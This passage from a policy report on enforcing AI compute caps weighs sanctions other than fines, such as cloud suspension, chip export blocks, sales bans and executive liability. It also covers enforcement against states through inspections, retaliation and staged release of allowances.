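### Sanctions other than fines

A regulator can deny a holder something it needs instead of taking its money. This works against holders that can't pay, and it can work faster, but it often harms other people.

| Holder | A fast sanction | Who else it would hurt |
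|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Block shipments that lack allowances | Customers waiting for chips |
| Cloud provider | Stop it from taking new customers or running its own AI jobs | Developers looking for compute |
| Developer | Suspend its research jobs, then its other cloud access | Its users, if the suspension is wide |
| State | Block exports of new chips to it | Firms there that obeyed the rules |

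Suspending cloud access is a suitable penalty for a developer like D, which rents 85% of its chips. Its cloud providers could stop its research within hours and leave its chatbot running. A threat to shut down a large cloud provider is much less credible, because it would also cut off customers that had broken no rules.

Refusing new chips, the penalty Belfield's proposal relies on, does nothing about a finished training run, but it hurts a firm that is growing quickly. After a six-month ban, a developer that had planned to grow its compute roughly fourfold a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, would have only half the compute it expected.

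A government could also ban D from selling a model that it trained with uncovered compute. Unlike a suspension, a sales ban still penalizes D to some extent after the training run has ended, because it takes away the income D hoped to earn from the model. D could still use the model internally, however, and if a small country imposed the ban alone, D might leave its market.

Personal liability applies to executives even when their company is bankrupt or expects a rescue. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that senior managers in British finance can face penalties themselves if they breach their conduct rules. But it also argues that regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, since good management can reduce risks but never remove them. Under a compute cap, an executive could sign the yearly report and be liable for a figure they knew was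 false, but not for a faulty meter. This would deter fraud better than carelessness, and it would have little effect on executives abroad.

Governments can also reward compliance. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into public procurement, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. The same contracts could require suppliers to have kept within their compute allowances. This would matter to a cloud provider with large government customers but would hardly affect a start-up with none.

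### When the holder is a state

States can hide more than firms can, and they control the police who might be looking for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that relevant employees regularly visit a building secured by foreign inspectors, where they can talk in private. Since all of them would go, a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informant.

Most states with large AI industries could afford a fine, but no court can collect it if they refuse to pay. Nuclear inspections have the same weakness, because the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance but leaves enforcement to governments. It mainly does this by reporting to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft agreement also needs both countries' consent, so it could hardly punish either.

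Other countries would then have to act themselves. Baker and colleagues list options including economic sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. Most of these would also hurt the country that used them, so Baker and colleagues hope the threat alone would be enough. Withholding chips would be a serious threat to Malaysia but less of one to China, which makes its own. The United States would be vulnerable too, since it depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

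A country could also respond to a violation by breaking the rules itself. If Country A used 3 billion chip-hours too many and Country B did the same in reply, neither would gain an advantage, but total use would reach 137 billion under a cap of 131 billion. Deducting the 3 billion from Country A's next share would do less damage to the cap, if Country A still wanted to be in the agreement.

An international body could limit the damage from cheating by releasing allowances in stages. Country A would receive its yearly 40 billion in quarterly instalments of 10 billion, each released only after inspectors had approved its accounts for the previous quarter. If it cheated, its firms would, within months, lose the right to use more compute. But the data centres would still be on its territory, and only its government could switch them off.
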